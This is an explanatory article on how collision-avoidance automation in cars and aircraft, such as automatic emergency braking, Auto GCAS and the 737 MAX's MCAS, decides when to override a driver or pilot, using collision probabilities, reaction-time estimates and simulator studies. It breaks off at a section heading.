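# When a machine should override its operator to avoid a collision: setting a probability threshold that depends on severity

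## What it means for a machine to override its operator

Some cars and aircraft can take control from their operator when a collision looks likely and little time remains to prevent it. For example, a driver may be looking away from the road when the car ahead has stopped. Her car's sensors detect something ahead, and for a short while hard braking would still prevent a crash. The car can either brake automatically or leave her in control. But the sensor data may not show whether the object is a car or a shadow, or whether the driver is already moving her foot to the brake. Someone must therefore decide in advance how probable a crash has to be before the car brakes automatically.

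A machine overrides its operator, such as a driver or pilot, when it replaces or opposes that person's control without being asked to. Cruise control is not an override, because the driver switches it on. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, call an override a machine-initiated trading of authority, in which the machine temporarily takes command at a time determined by its own assessment of the situation. Engineers also use "override" for the opposite case, in which a pilot overpowers the automation.

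Automatic emergency braking (AEB), the system in the opening case, applies the brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver has not braked, or adds force to the driver's own braking. US police reported nearly 2.2 million rear-end crashes involving light vehicles in 2019, according to *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the Federal Register rule that requires AEB on new cars in the United States.

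The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts an aircraft's path, compares it with stored terrain heights and takes the controls if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. In a fighter, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. ACAS X, a family of systems that keep aircraft from hitting one another, mainly advises the pilot. It issues an instruction, such as to climb or descend, and the pilot flies the manoeuvre.

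### The two errors

An unneeded override happens when the machine takes control although no collision would have happened under the operator's control. Drivers call this phantom braking, and regulators call it false activation. In May 2023, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints of automatic braking with no obstacle in the road. In some of these incidents, the truck stopped completely in its travel lane. Land Line's trade-press report *NHTSA* states that the investigation was still open in November 2026 and that truckers have blamed other false activations on the shadows of overpasses and on guardrails along curves. The 18 complaints show that the error occurs on real roads, but not how often, because nobody has compared them with the number of miles driven or the number of crashes that the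 same trucks avoided.

A missed override occurs when neither the operator nor the machine prevents a collision that the machine could have prevented. It is harder to observe than an unnecessary override, because the crash looks like any other and an investigator has to work out what the machine might have done. Track tests give some indication. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, a November 2026 press release, describes automatic emergency braking as standard on almost all light vehicles, but reports that in preliminary tests model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Some of that contact may come from braking that began in time but was too weak, so the tests do not isolate missed overrides. The agency proposed to move the main compliance deadline from 2029 to 2031, and in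 the same notice asked for data on the opposite error, false-positive braking, and on the dangers of unexpected braking.

Lowering the threshold, the probability of collision above which the machine acts, reduces missed overrides but increases unneeded ones. Suppose a car meets 100 situations in each of which its computer correctly puts the chance of a collision at 30 per cent if the driver keeps control. About 30 will end in a collision and 70 will not, but the car cannot tell from its sensor data which are which. With a threshold of 50 per cent, it never brakes, so there are no unneeded overrides but about 30 missed ones, if braking would have worked. Lowering the threshold to 20 per cent makes it brake every time, which leaves no missed overrides but about 70 unneeded ones. No threshold eliminates both errors. Better evidence would, by separating the dangerous situations from the harmless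 ones, but some of it becomes available only later, when there is less time to avoid a collision.

Both unneeded and missed overrides can cause harm. A car that brakes hard on a clear road may be struck from behind, as Inagaki and Sheridan point out. Unneeded overrides can also lead to missed ones later, because pilots switch off a system that keeps interfering with normal flying. *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the FAA VAIL Project's introduction to an open-source version of Auto GCAS, makes this concern central to the design.

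Inagaki and Sheridan remark that engineers are by nature conservative and accept more false alarms to have fewer missed detections. The Auto GCAS requirements take the opposite approach. Their priorities, in order, are to do no harm, not to interfere with the pilot, and to avoid the ground. If the system cannot establish that acting would make things safer, it does nothing. One reason for the difference may be that a false alarm usually just annoys the operator, whereas a false pull-up moves the aircraft.

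### Acting late and acting wrongly

The driver in the opening case is in danger because she has failed to act. A driver can also create danger by acting, for example by starting to change lanes without noticing a faster vehicle coming up from behind in the next lane. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, calls the first kind of error omission-like and the second commission-like. The machine corrects an omission-like error by supplying the missing action, but to correct a commission-like error it has to stop something the driver is trying to do.

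People seem to react very differently to a machine that acts when they have failed to and one that blocks what they are trying to do. Inagaki and two colleagues compared warnings with automatic action in driving-simulator experiments in 2007 and 2008, and Inagaki and Sheridan summarise the results. In both situations, automatic action prevented more accidents than warnings did when drivers disregarded the warnings. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they were late to brake, but despite the safety benefit they did not fully accept a system that blocked their lane change. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do but are reluctant to let it stop them from doing what they want. The simulated system never made a mistake, so this reluctance cannot have come from experience of false interventions. On a real road, where the machine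 is sometimes wrong, drivers have a further reason to object.

The evidence the machine needs also differs. A car can easily detect whether the driver is pressing the brake pedal. But to stop a lane change in time, it has to infer the driver's intention, for instance from more frequent glances at the side mirror, and such inferences fail more often.

The brake pedal alone does not show whether a driver is reacting late. Charles Billings, a NASA researcher on cockpit automation, noted in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991) that a monitoring system cannot distinguish a pilot's conscious decision to do nothing from a failure to act. A driver who has not braked may likewise have seen the stopped car and be about to steer round it. Automatic braking at that moment, though meant to help a late driver, would interfere with a competent driver's plan.

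### The principle of final human authority

All such systems conflict with a principle from aviation, usually stated as "the human must have final authority over the automation." Inagaki and Sheridan quote this wording in order to dispute it. Billings made the principle the first of what he called human-centred automation, meaning automation that works cooperatively with human operators in pursuit of stated objectives. He reasoned that the pilot must be in command because the pilot bears the ultimate responsibility for the safety of the flight, and US federal regulations give the pilot in command essentially unlimited authority to meet that responsibility. Similarly, the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires every driver to have the vehicle under control in all circumstances. Inagaki concludes that a system that only warns the driver complies fully with this rule, but one that acts by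 itself does not.

A second argument for the principle is that neither automation nor its designers can foresee every possibility in a complex environment, so the operator's experience and judgement must cover the rest. *Flight to the Future* (1997), the National Research Council's study of human factors in air traffic control, makes this point. Billings described an incident in which the pilots of a wide-body airliner had to bank abruptly to 50 degrees to avoid a collision. In several other incidents, pilots exceeded the legal limits on the load that a manoeuvre may put on the airframe, and nearly all of those aircraft survived, though with damage. Hard limits built into the controls would have made these manoeuvres impossible. He also described engine controllers that cut an engine to idle when it ran too fast, whether or not the aircraft's other engines were working. He advised designers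 not to take away the pilot's power to exceed normal limits "without truly compelling reasons".

The objection to this principle is that authority means little when no human could respond in time. Fighter pilots fly into the ground because they are disoriented or distracted, or because a hard turn has made them lose consciousness. An unconscious pilot can neither respond to a warning nor exercise authority. According to the FAA VAIL Project, the F-16 had gone more than eight years since it received Auto GCAS without an accident in which a sound aircraft flew into the ground. A driver with half a second left is awake but hardly more able to respond. Inagaki and Sheridan add that an operator can understand the situation perfectly and still be unable to act soon enough. They argue that it may then be unwise to hold the operator responsible merely because a rule had assigned all the authority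 to the human.

This reply challenges the basis of Billings's argument. If pilots must have authority because they are responsible, and nobody can fairly be held responsible for what they had no time to prevent, then the argument doesn't support giving pilots authority in those last moments. Billings himself allowed for something close to this when he wrote that designers must use automation where a task is so time-critical that humans may be unable to perform it effectively. His second argument still holds, because a designer is no less likely to have failed to foresee an odd situation when time is short, and Inagaki and Sheridan agree that it would be too optimistic to assume that the computer never misjudges. The principle therefore applies only while operators have a real chance of using their authority well, and the machine has to estimate that chance.

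Regulators have also worried that drivers who know the car will brake for them will stop watching the road. Inagaki reports that because of this concern, early pre-crash braking in Japan was designed to soften collisions rather than avoid them. He doubts that the concern applies to emergency braking, because the system works for only a few seconds, too short a time for a driver to do anything useful with the attention saved. This seems to overlook the time before an emergency, when a driver who trusts the brakes could spend minutes looking at a phone. Inagaki's argument is purely theoretical, and measurements are needed to show whether drivers actually behave this way.

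### The quantities behind a threshold

If the operator's authority depends on a chance, the designer needs to say which chance. The threat probability, written p, is the probability that a collision follows if neither the operator nor the machine acts to prevent it. For the driver who is changing lanes, that means the lane change simply continues as begun. The operator's chance, h, is the probability that the operator prevents the collision in the time left. From these two comes the collision probability, q, the probability of a collision if the operator keeps control:

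q = p × (1 − h)

Suppose, again with invented figures, that p is 0.8. If the driver is watching the road and has a 90 per cent chance of stopping in time, q is 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08. If she is looking away and has only a 25 per cent chance, q is 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6. A car with a threshold of 0.3 would brake in the second case but not the first. A car that measured only the distance and speed of the obstacle would have to treat the two cases alike, because the road ahead is the same in both.

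The threshold is the value of q above which the machine overrides the operator. Severity is how much harm the collision would do, and to whom. q does not measure severity, so it can be the same for a collision that would scrape a bumper and one that would kill a pedestrian.

Anyone who builds such a machine therefore faces three questions. The first is when it should override, which requires estimating p and h while both are changing and deciding whether to act at once or wait for better evidence. The second is how the threshold should depend on severity. The speeds that make a collision deadly can also make needless hard braking dangerous, so the calculation has to include both harms, and a greater possible harm from collision is not enough by itself to justify acting on weaker evidence. The third is who is responsible for the threshold. The driver in the opening case did not choose it and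 has probably never seen it. The people in the car behind, who may run into her if the machine brakes for a shadow, had no say in it either.

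## Choosing between a warning, a resistible intervention and a full override

A machine that detects a likely collision can sound a warning and leave the operator to act. It can also apply a resistible intervention, an override that the operator can overcome at once, for example by pushing harder on a stiffened steering wheel. Or it can apply a full override, which the operator cannot overcome while it lasts. Inagaki and Sheridan call a resistible intervention soft protection and a full override hard protection. Each form prevents a different share of collisions and does a different amount of harm when there is no danger, so a designer has to choose the form before setting the threshold.

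### Warning the driver or braking for her

Inagaki and Sheridan compare these options with a small probability model. In their simpler case, a driver has not braked for a car slowing sharply ahead. The computer first classifies the traffic as safe or unsafe, and it checks whether the driver is already braking only if it classifies the traffic as unsafe. If it judges that the driver isn't braking, it either sounds a warning or applies the brakes. Both judgments can be wrong. The model assumes that an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely, and that the warning and the brakes always work.

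Suppose the danger is real and the driver has done nothing. Automatic braking prevents the collision if both classifications are correct. A warning needs the driver to respond as well:

prevention by braking = P(danger recognised) × P(inaction recognised)

prevention by warning = P(danger recognised) × P(inaction recognised) × P(driver responds)

Suppose the computer recognises 95 per cent of real dangers and 98 per cent of cases in which the driver is not braking, and drivers respond in time to 70 per cent of warnings. In 1,000 emergencies in which the driver is not braking, automatic braking prevents about 931 collisions (1,000 × 0.95 × 0.98) and warnings prevent about 652 (931 × 0.7). The difference of 279 is entirely due to drivers not responding in time to correct warnings. Automatic braking fails to prevent 69 collisions, because the computer does not recognise the danger in 50 cases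 and wrongly concludes that the driver is already braking in 19.

On a safe road, the two systems misfire equally often. A misfire happens when the computer wrongly classifies a safe situation as unsafe and correctly detects that the driver is not braking. If the first happens in 1 per cent of safe situations and the second 98 per cent of the time, either system misfires in 0.01 × 0.98 of safe situations, or about 10 in every 1,000. The driver's response does not affect this rate, because a false warning counts as a misfire whether or not she obeys it.

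This equality depends on both systems acting at the same moment on the same evidence, which real systems would rarely do. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that a computer could reduce its misfires by collecting evidence until the last possible moment, but a driver warned that late has less time to react. Automatic brakes can wait longer than a warning can, so a warning system will have either more misfires or a response rate below 70 per cent.

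The model also leaves out the operator's chance, h. It assumes that a driver who has not yet braked will not brake unless prompted, although some of the 1,000 drivers would have braked at the last moment anyway. This exaggerates the benefit of either system over no system. It does not change the gap between the two systems, because drivers who fail to respond to a warning would not have avoided the collision without one.

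### Why a misfire costs more when the machine acts

A false warning affects the car's motion only if the driver acts on it. She can look up, see that nothing is there and carry on. Drivers ignore 30 per cent of correct warnings, and they are equally free to ignore false ones. Automatic braking removes this check because the car has already slowed by the time the driver can judge whether it should have, and the driver behind has to react.

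The difference is much smaller if the danger is real and the computer has failed to notice that the driver is already braking. Inagaki and Sheridan expect her to feel somewhat stronger braking than she intended if the computer also brakes, while a redundant warning might confuse or annoy her. They also expect this mistake to be rare, since braking is easy to detect.

Drivers can also come to depend on warnings, which is a less visible drawback. Itoh, in *Human Monitoring-Based Driving Support*, describes a simulator experiment that compared two timings of a collision warning for distracted drivers. One warning sounded early, at a moment calculated from stopping distance, and the other sounded when that driver would usually brake. In the trials where the car ahead braked hardest, drivers collided in 10 of 200 without a warning, 3 of 200 with the personal timing and none of 200 with the early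 warning. But drivers with the early warning also began braking unnecessarily early, perhaps because they had switched from braking when the road looked dangerous to braking when they heard the sound. Itoh cites an earlier experiment in which some drivers made this switch and then braked much later when the warning failed to sound. The early warning was best as long as it never failed, so its collision count alone is not enough reason to choose it.

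### Stopping a lane change

In Inagaki and Sheridan's other case, a driver changes lanes into the path of a faster car. Here the computer makes its checks in the opposite order, first inferring that the driver is about to change lanes and then checking whether the next lane is clear. If it isn't, the computer can warn her, stiffen the steering wheel slightly or cancel her steering altogether.

A full override prevents a collision whenever the computer correctly recognises both the intended lane change and the car approaching from behind. A stiffened wheel or a warning works only if the driver also gives up the lane change. Suppose, using invented figures, that the computer recognises 85 per cent of intended lane changes and 95 per cent of cars approaching from behind. A full override then prevents 81 per cent of the collisions (0.85 × 0.95 = 0.81). If 80 per cent of drivers yield to a stiff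 wheel and 70 per cent to a warning, the stiff wheel prevents 65 per cent and the warning 57 per cent. The stiff wheel prevents more collisions here because the example assumes that more drivers yield to it. Only an experiment can show whether drivers do yield more readily to a force than to a sound.

When the next lane is clear, all three forms misfire equally often. A wrong warning is a nuisance, and a driver can overcome a wrongly stiffened wheel by pushing harder, but a wrong full override prevents a safe lane change. Inagaki and Sheridan doubt that designers can easily make such mistakes rarer, partly because drivers differ in skill and in how they perceive risk. A gap that looks ample to one driver will look too small to another, so no single setting will seem right to both.

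A warning can be more intrusive than a resistible intervention. If the computer wrongly infers that a driver wants to change lanes, a warning interrupts her during normal driving. If the computer silently stiffens the wheel instead, she may not notice, because she would feel it only if she tried to steer. Adding a sound to tell her that the wheel has stiffened removes this advantage.

### What drivers did in the simulator

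Inagaki and Sheridan summarise two simulator experiments. *Support by Warning or by Action* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2007) reports the earlier one, which compared an audible warning, automatic action and no support. *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring* (Inagaki and Itoh, 2006) gives the accident counts for what appears to be the same experiment.

Ten students aged 21 to 24 drove a moving simulator at about 80 km/h on a two-lane motorway with occasional lane closures. Every three seconds, a recorded voice asked them to add two single-digit numbers, which kept their attention partly off the road. In one scenario, their lane closed and a faster car approached in their blind spot as they prepared to move over. Without support, the drivers collided in 13 of 20 encounters, compared with 1 of 20 with a warning and 3 of 20 with a full override that cancelled their steering.

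In another scenario, the other lane closed and a faster car cut in ahead, then braked hard. Drivers collided in 7 of 20 encounters without support, in 2 of 20 with a warning and in none with automatic braking.

Each driver also rated the support's effectiveness and acceptability on a ten-point scale. For braking, Inagaki and Itoh found no significant difference between warning and action on either rating. For the lane change, drivers considered the two about equally effective but found the full override significantly less acceptable than the warning. This matches the reluctance that Inagaki and Sheridan describe. Inagaki and Itoh concluded that action was preferable for braking and a warning was preferable for the lane change.

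Inagaki and Itoh's summary favoured action in both situations when drivers disregarded the warnings, but the accident counts qualify that conclusion. In the lane-change scenario, almost no drivers disregarded the warnings, and there were three collisions with the full override and one with the warning. Inagaki and Itoh do not explain the three collisions, which should not have happened if the computer had cancelled the steering every time. The difference is too small to rank the two forms of support. The improvement over driving without support is much larger, but every driver did the unsupported runs first, so practice may explain some of it.

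Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2008), in *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations*, replaced the full override with a slightly stiffened steering wheel. In Itoh's counts for four lane-change situations with ten drivers in each, drivers collided in 18 of 40 encounters without support, 4 of 40 with a warning and 2 of 40 with the stiff wheel. All four collisions after a warning occurred in the same situation, where every driver without support crashed and none with the stiff wheel did.

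The failures of the stiff wheel had a different cause. Itoh's interpretation is that the driver thought the wheel was reacting to a car visible in the mirror rather than to the hidden car that was about to hit, judged the visible car to be no threat, and overcame the resistance. Inagaki (2008), in *Smart Collaboration Between Humans and Machines Based on Mutual Understanding*, sees this as the typical weakness of resistible interventions, because an operator with a false belief can cancel correct help. The weakness of a full override is that it can surprise an operator who does not understand what the machine is doing. Drivers can tell from a stiff wheel that something is wrong with the manoeuvre, but not what, so the wheel probably needs a display that shows where the danger is.

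### How hard the wheel should push

The Japanese experiments assumed a computer that made no mistakes. Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues deliberately included mistakes in *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (2020). In their simulator, a pedestrian, a deer or another vehicle moved into the lane about one second ahead of a car travelling at a constant 60 km/h. Neither the driver nor the automation could brake, so they could avoid a collision only by steering, and the automation steered left.

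The 48 drivers were divided into three groups of 16. In the light-wheel group, a motor turned the steering wheel with a force the driver could overcome fairly easily. In the stiff-wheel group, the motor pushed about three times as hard. In the disconnected group, drivers could feel the wheel moving but the car ignored their steering, so the intervention was a full override. Each driver met eight obstacles that the automation handled correctly. On the last run, the automation failed without notice. For half of the drivers it did nothing about a real obstacle, and for the other half it steered towards oncoming traffic although the lane ahead was clear.

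| Collisions | Light wheel | Stiff wheel | Disconnected wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation steered correctly | 29 of 128 | 6 of 128 | 0 of 128 |
| Automation did nothing | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Automation steered wrongly | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

When the automation steered correctly, some drivers were startled by the wheel moving on its own and steered back into the obstacle. A stiffer wheel reduced the effect of their steering, but it also made the automation's mistakes harder to correct. Drivers in the stiff-wheel group said that they had recognised the failure but could not overpower the wheel in time. The intervention was nominally resistible, since a determined driver was strong enough to overpower the wheel, but with about a second to notice, decide and push, seven out of eight failed. Whether an intervention is resistible therefore depends on the time available and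 the operator's surprise as well as on the force.

When the automation did nothing, drivers with less control also had more collisions, but with eight drivers per group the differences were not statistically significant. The results for wrong steering were significant but came from equally few drivers. Bhardwaj and colleagues had also told all the drivers that the automation would always help, and it had just done so eight times in a row. This probably made the drivers react more slowly than they would in a car they distrusted, although owners of a reliable car would trust it in much the same way.

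### Rules that let the operator interrupt

Regulators have mostly favoured letting the operator overrule the machine. Inagaki reports that the guidelines of Japan's Advanced Safety Vehicle project, a joint programme of government, industry and universities, require a system to let the driver override it while it is acting.

The Convention on Road Traffic, usually called the Vienna Convention, became more permissive in March 2016, when an amendment to Article 8 took effect. Under the amendment, a system that influences how a vehicle is driven counts as compatible with the driver's duty of control if it complies with the international technical regulations for vehicles, or if the driver can override it or switch it off. The Convention itself therefore does not require that the driver be able to interrupt a system that meets the technical regulations, although those regulations may require it.

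UN Regulation No. 152 covers AEB in cars and light vans. When the car is closing on another car too fast for the brakes to avoid a collision, the system must warn the driver at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking starts. If the system could not have anticipated the collision that early, it may give the warning as late as the start of braking. The driver must be able to interrupt both the warning and the braking. The regulation allows any positive action that shows awareness of the emergency to do this, and gives pressing the accelerator to the floor and operating the direction indicator as examples.

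These actions are evidence as well as commands. A driver who signals and pulls out has probably seen the stopped car and chosen to go round it, which the system can't tell from an unpressed brake pedal. But a driver who panics and hits the accelerator instead of the brake can also appear to be acting deliberately, and may cancel braking that she needs.

The right to interrupt also helps drivers less than it appears to. A car at 20 metres per second covers 16 metres in 0.8 seconds, and a driver who was looking at her phone has to look up, understand the scene and choose an action within that distance. Inagaki considers it unrealistic to expect a driver to correct automatic braking once it has begun, since she would have to notice what the system was doing, decide that it was wrong and intervene within a few seconds. AEB is legally resistible, but for an inattentive driver it comes close to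 a full override. The right to interrupt mainly protects drivers who were already paying attention, who are also the most likely to have had a plan that the braking would spoil.

### MCAS: an override that came back

On the Boeing 737 MAX, a wrong override could start again after the pilots had stopped it, whereas a single wrong override by a car's brakes ends when the car stops or the driver interrupts it. The 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was flight-control software meant to prevent stalls, in which the wings lose lift because the nose is too high relative to the oncoming air. It was not designed to prevent collisions, but it raised the same question of how much authority a machine should have over its operator. When a sensor indicated too high an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down. It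 relied on one sensor at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

The pilots could resist MCAS with electric switches on the control column, which stopped it and moved the stabiliser back. But if the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS started again five seconds after the pilot released the switch. Pulling back on the column did not interrupt MCAS, although on earlier 737s it had interrupted automatic nose-down movement of the stabiliser. Pilots could cut off the stabiliser's electric motor completely with two other switches, but they first had to recognise what was happening, and Boeing had not described MCAS in the flight crew manual.

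Boeing's design depended on the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds, according to the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's final report on the 737 MAX, published in September 2020. The same report describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing's tests had reproduced the movement of the stabiliser but not the sensor fault that would cause it, so the test pilots did not face the other alarms that the fault would set off. The airline crews had to find the cause while dealing with several warnings at once.

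A designer's estimate of the harm from a mistaken override depends on how quickly they assume the operator will correct it. An error that pilots correct in four seconds is a brief disturbance, but it can destroy the aircraft if they need more than ten seconds and the system starts again after each correction. A designer who underestimates the response time will therefore set the probability threshold for an override too low.

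When the US Federal Aviation Administration let the Boeing 737 MAX return to service in November 2020, it required changes to the aircraft's MCAS software. MCAS now compares two angle-of-attack sensors, acts only once per high-angle event, and cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract by pulling on the column. Comparing the sensors makes misfires rarer, and the other two changes limit the harm when one occurs.

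The ban on repetition applies more widely, because an operator's opposition is evidence that the machine may be wrong. MCAS did not use that evidence and acted on the same faulty reading each time. Opposition alone does not prove the machine wrong, though, since many of the drivers in the light-wheel group fought steering that would have saved them. A pilot who has corrected the machine three times over half a minute is much more likely to be acting on considered judgement than a driver who jerks the wheel in the first half-second.

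### A separate threshold for each form

A warning, a resistible intervention and a full override need different thresholds because they differ in how much harm they prevent and how much they do when unneeded. The threshold should rise with the harm an intervention does when unneeded and fall with the harm it prevents. A mistaken warning does little harm, and the driver needs time to respond, so the machine should warn early, at a low collision probability. A full override prevents the most collisions when the machine is right, but it needs stronger evidence because the driver cannot correct its mistakes.

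The results of Bhardwaj and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how likely the automation must be to steer correctly before a stiff wheel is better than a light one. When the automation steered correctly, changing from the light to the stiff wheel prevented 23 collisions in 128 encounters, or 18 per 100. When it steered wrongly, the same change caused 4 more collisions in 8 encounters, or 50 per 100. If every collision is equally bad, the stiff wheel is better only when the chance that the automation is steering correctly exceeds 50 ÷ (50 + 18), or about 74 per cent. Below that, the car should steer with the light wheel or not steer at all.

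The figure of 74 per cent is a rough estimate. If a larger experiment found 25 extra collisions per 100 wrong steers instead of 50, the figure would fall to 58 per cent. It would also be lower on an empty road, because wrong steering in this experiment always led towards oncoming traffic. The general conclusion that stronger intervention requires higher confidence is more reliable than the exact figure. It agrees with the recommendation by Bhardwaj and colleagues that the automation should push hard when its confidence is high and let the driver overpower it when its confidence is low.

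A system can also use these forms in sequence during the same emergency. Inagaki describes a layered system that first warns the driver and takes control only if the problem persists or too little time remains for her to deal with it. In an invented example, a car warns at a collision probability of 0.2 and brakes at 0.6. It estimates the threat probability at 0.8 and the driver's chance of preventing the collision at 0.6. The collision probability is then 0.8 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.32, enough for a warning but not for braking. A second later she has not reacted, so the computer lowers her chance to 0.2. The collision probability rises to 0.8 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64, and the car brakes.

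## Estimating whether the operator can still prevent the collision

In the last example, the car lowered its estimate of h, the driver's chance of preventing the collision, from 0.6 to 0.2 because a second had passed without a reaction. Those figures were invented. To get real ones, a designer has to estimate how much time the driver has and how quickly she is likely to react. The time can be calculated from speed and distance, but her reaction is harder to predict because it depends on what she has seen, what she expects and whether she is looking at the road.

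### The time budget

Time to collision is the time until impact if present speeds and directions continue. The avoiding manoeuvre uses up part of it. The operator has to perceive the danger, decide what to do and move a hand or foot in what remains:

time budget = time to collision − time the manoeuvre needs

A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 20² ÷ (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. At its present speed it would cover that distance in 1.25 seconds, so to avoid hitting a stationary obstacle it must start braking at least that long before the predicted impact. If the obstacle appears 40 metres away, 2.0 seconds before the predicted impact, the driver has 0.75 seconds to start braking.

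Whether 0.75 seconds is enough varies from driver to driver and from one occasion to the next. Traffic researchers often describe reaction times with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. Very fast reactions are rare, and there is a long tail of slow ones. The example uses an illustrative distribution with a median of 1.2 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.4, so that about two-thirds of reactions take between 0.8 and 1.8 seconds. The operator's chance is the share of reactions that fit within the budget:

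h = Φ(ln(budget ÷ median) ÷ log standard deviation)

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve's area to the left of a given point. For a budget of 0.75 seconds, ln(0.75 ÷ 1.2) ÷ 0.4 is −1.175, so h is about 0.12. If the obstacle had appeared one second earlier, the budget would be 1.75 seconds and h would be about 0.83.

The road surface also changes how early the car must brake. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (Lowe and Guvenç, 2021) gives friction coefficients of 0.8 to 1 for dry asphalt, 0.7 to 0.8 for wet asphalt and 0.2 to 0.3 for packed snow. With a coefficient of 0.7, the car can brake at only about 6.9 m/s², so it must start braking 1.46 seconds before impact, and h drops to 0.02. On packed snow it would have to start about four seconds before impact, so neither the driver nor the automatic brakes could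 stop the car in time.

The calculation assumes that the brakes reach full force as soon as the reaction time ends, so the running example counts reaction time up to full braking. According to Visual Expert, a website on human reaction times, most studies measure only until the driver's foot touches the pedal, and the brakes take an estimated 0.3 seconds more to engage in an emergency. If the median of 1.2 seconds were measured that way, the driver would have to touch the pedal within 0.45 seconds to prevent the collision, and h would fall below 0.01.

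A driver who brakes too late to prevent a collision may still make it less severe. The median driver, who brakes after 1.2 seconds, hits the obstacle at 12 metres per second instead of 20. This counts as a failure in h, which measures only whether she prevents the collision, so the calculation has to account for the lower speed through severity.

### When the driver can steer

The driver could also steer round the obstacle. Suppose she must move the car 2 metres sideways and can sustain a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s². Ignoring the short delay before the car starts to turn, this takes √(2 × 2 ÷ 5), or about 0.9 seconds. The budget rises to 1.1 seconds and h to 0.41. Braking time grows in proportion to speed, but steering time does not depend on it. With these figures the two are equal at about 14 metres per second, and above that speed the driver can wait longer to steer than to brake.

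| Situation | Manoeuvre needs | Time budget | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle appears 2.0 s before impact, driver brakes | 1.25 s | 0.75 s | 0.12 |
| The same on a wet road | 1.46 s | 0.54 s | 0.02 |
| The same on a dry road, driver steers | 0.9 s | 1.1 s | 0.41 |
| Obstacle appears 3.0 s before impact, driver brakes | 1.25 s | 1.75 s | 0.83 |

The higher chance applies only if the next lane is clear and the driver steers. If half of all drivers steer and half brake, h is (0.5 × 0.41) + (0.5 × 0.12), or about 0.27.

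*Coming Back into the Loop* (Louw, Markkula and colleagues, 2017) shows how much the choice between braking and steering can matter. In the study, 75 drivers sat in a moving simulator while the car drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph. For 100 seconds, simulated fog hid some or all of the road from certain groups, and some drivers also had a task to do. A flashing symbol then prompted all the drivers to check the road, and three seconds later the car ahead braked hard. The analysis covered 124 responses. Sixteen of the 36 in which the driver only braked ended in a collision, compared with none of the 88 in which the driver steered, with or without braking first. But the analysis excluded 11 cases in which drivers steered while braking so hard that the car skidded and the steering had no effect, which makes steering look safer than it was.

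Drivers on real roads seem much less inclined to steer. In *A farewell to brake reaction times?*, Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016) analysed recordings of rear-end crashes and near-crashes involving cars, trucks and buses. The driver braked in 309 of the 323 events they kept, sometimes while also steering, and steered without braking in only four. The data may leave out drivers who steered round the danger early and smoothly, because they did not come close to crashing. Even so, a designer who assumes that drivers will steer whenever the next lane is empty will probably set h too high.

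### How quickly drivers react

Measured reaction times are broadly similar to the illustrative ones. *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations*, which draws on four braking studies, gives a mean of 1.1 seconds for an unexpected object and a 95th percentile of 2.0 seconds. In *Tuning Collision Warning Algorithms to Individual Drivers*, Rakhshan, Pishro-Nik and colleagues (2014) use a log-normal distribution for surprised drivers' reaction times, with a median of about 1.19 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.44. With a budget of 0.75 seconds, their distribution gives an h of about 0.15. A log-normal curve fitted to the braking studies has a median of about 1.0 seconds and gives 0.24, twice the value in the running example. With so short a budget, a 0.2-second difference in the median can double the driver's estimated chance.

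Some of the spread in reaction times depends on whether the driver expects to brake. Markkula and colleagues report typical values from a much-cited review published in 2000: 0.70 to 0.75 seconds when the driver fully expects to brake, 1.25 seconds for unexpected but common events such as brake lights ahead, and 1.5 seconds for surprises such as something moving into the car's path. The review found that expectation could change reaction times by a factor of two, while age, sex, mental load and urgency changed them somewhat. The driver's age alone is therefore of little use for estimating h.

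Some drivers are much slower than any of these averages. Teaching material from the University of Idaho puts an alert driver's reaction time at under 1 second but allows up to 3.5 seconds for others, depending on fatigue, experience, visibility and the hazard itself. A driver may also respond sooner after detecting and identifying a hazard before it enters the road, such as a child on the pavement who then runs out. For this reason, TRL's *Driver reaction times to familiar but unexpected events* advises collision investigators to adjust any standard range to the event.

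A population average also hides differences between individuals. Suppose one driver's reactions average 0.8 seconds and another's 1.4 seconds, each with a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds. If each has 0.75 seconds to react, the quicker driver has a 40 per cent chance of reacting in time and the slower one has almost none.

Rakhshan and colleagues simulated a warning system that uses data on its driver's own reaction times. The system could miss at most 1 per cent of the drivers who needed a warning. To meet that limit, a system that has only population data must warn anyone with less than 3.3 seconds to react, while one with the driver's own data can wait until the time left equals her average reaction time plus 0.47 seconds. Using the driver's own data reduced the share of warnings given to drivers who would have reacted in time anyway from over 60 per cent to 29.5 per cent. The simulation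 assumed that each driver's reaction times vary little around a stable average, which is less likely to hold for someone who is unusually tired or has just picked up a phone.

### Why a fixed reaction time misleads

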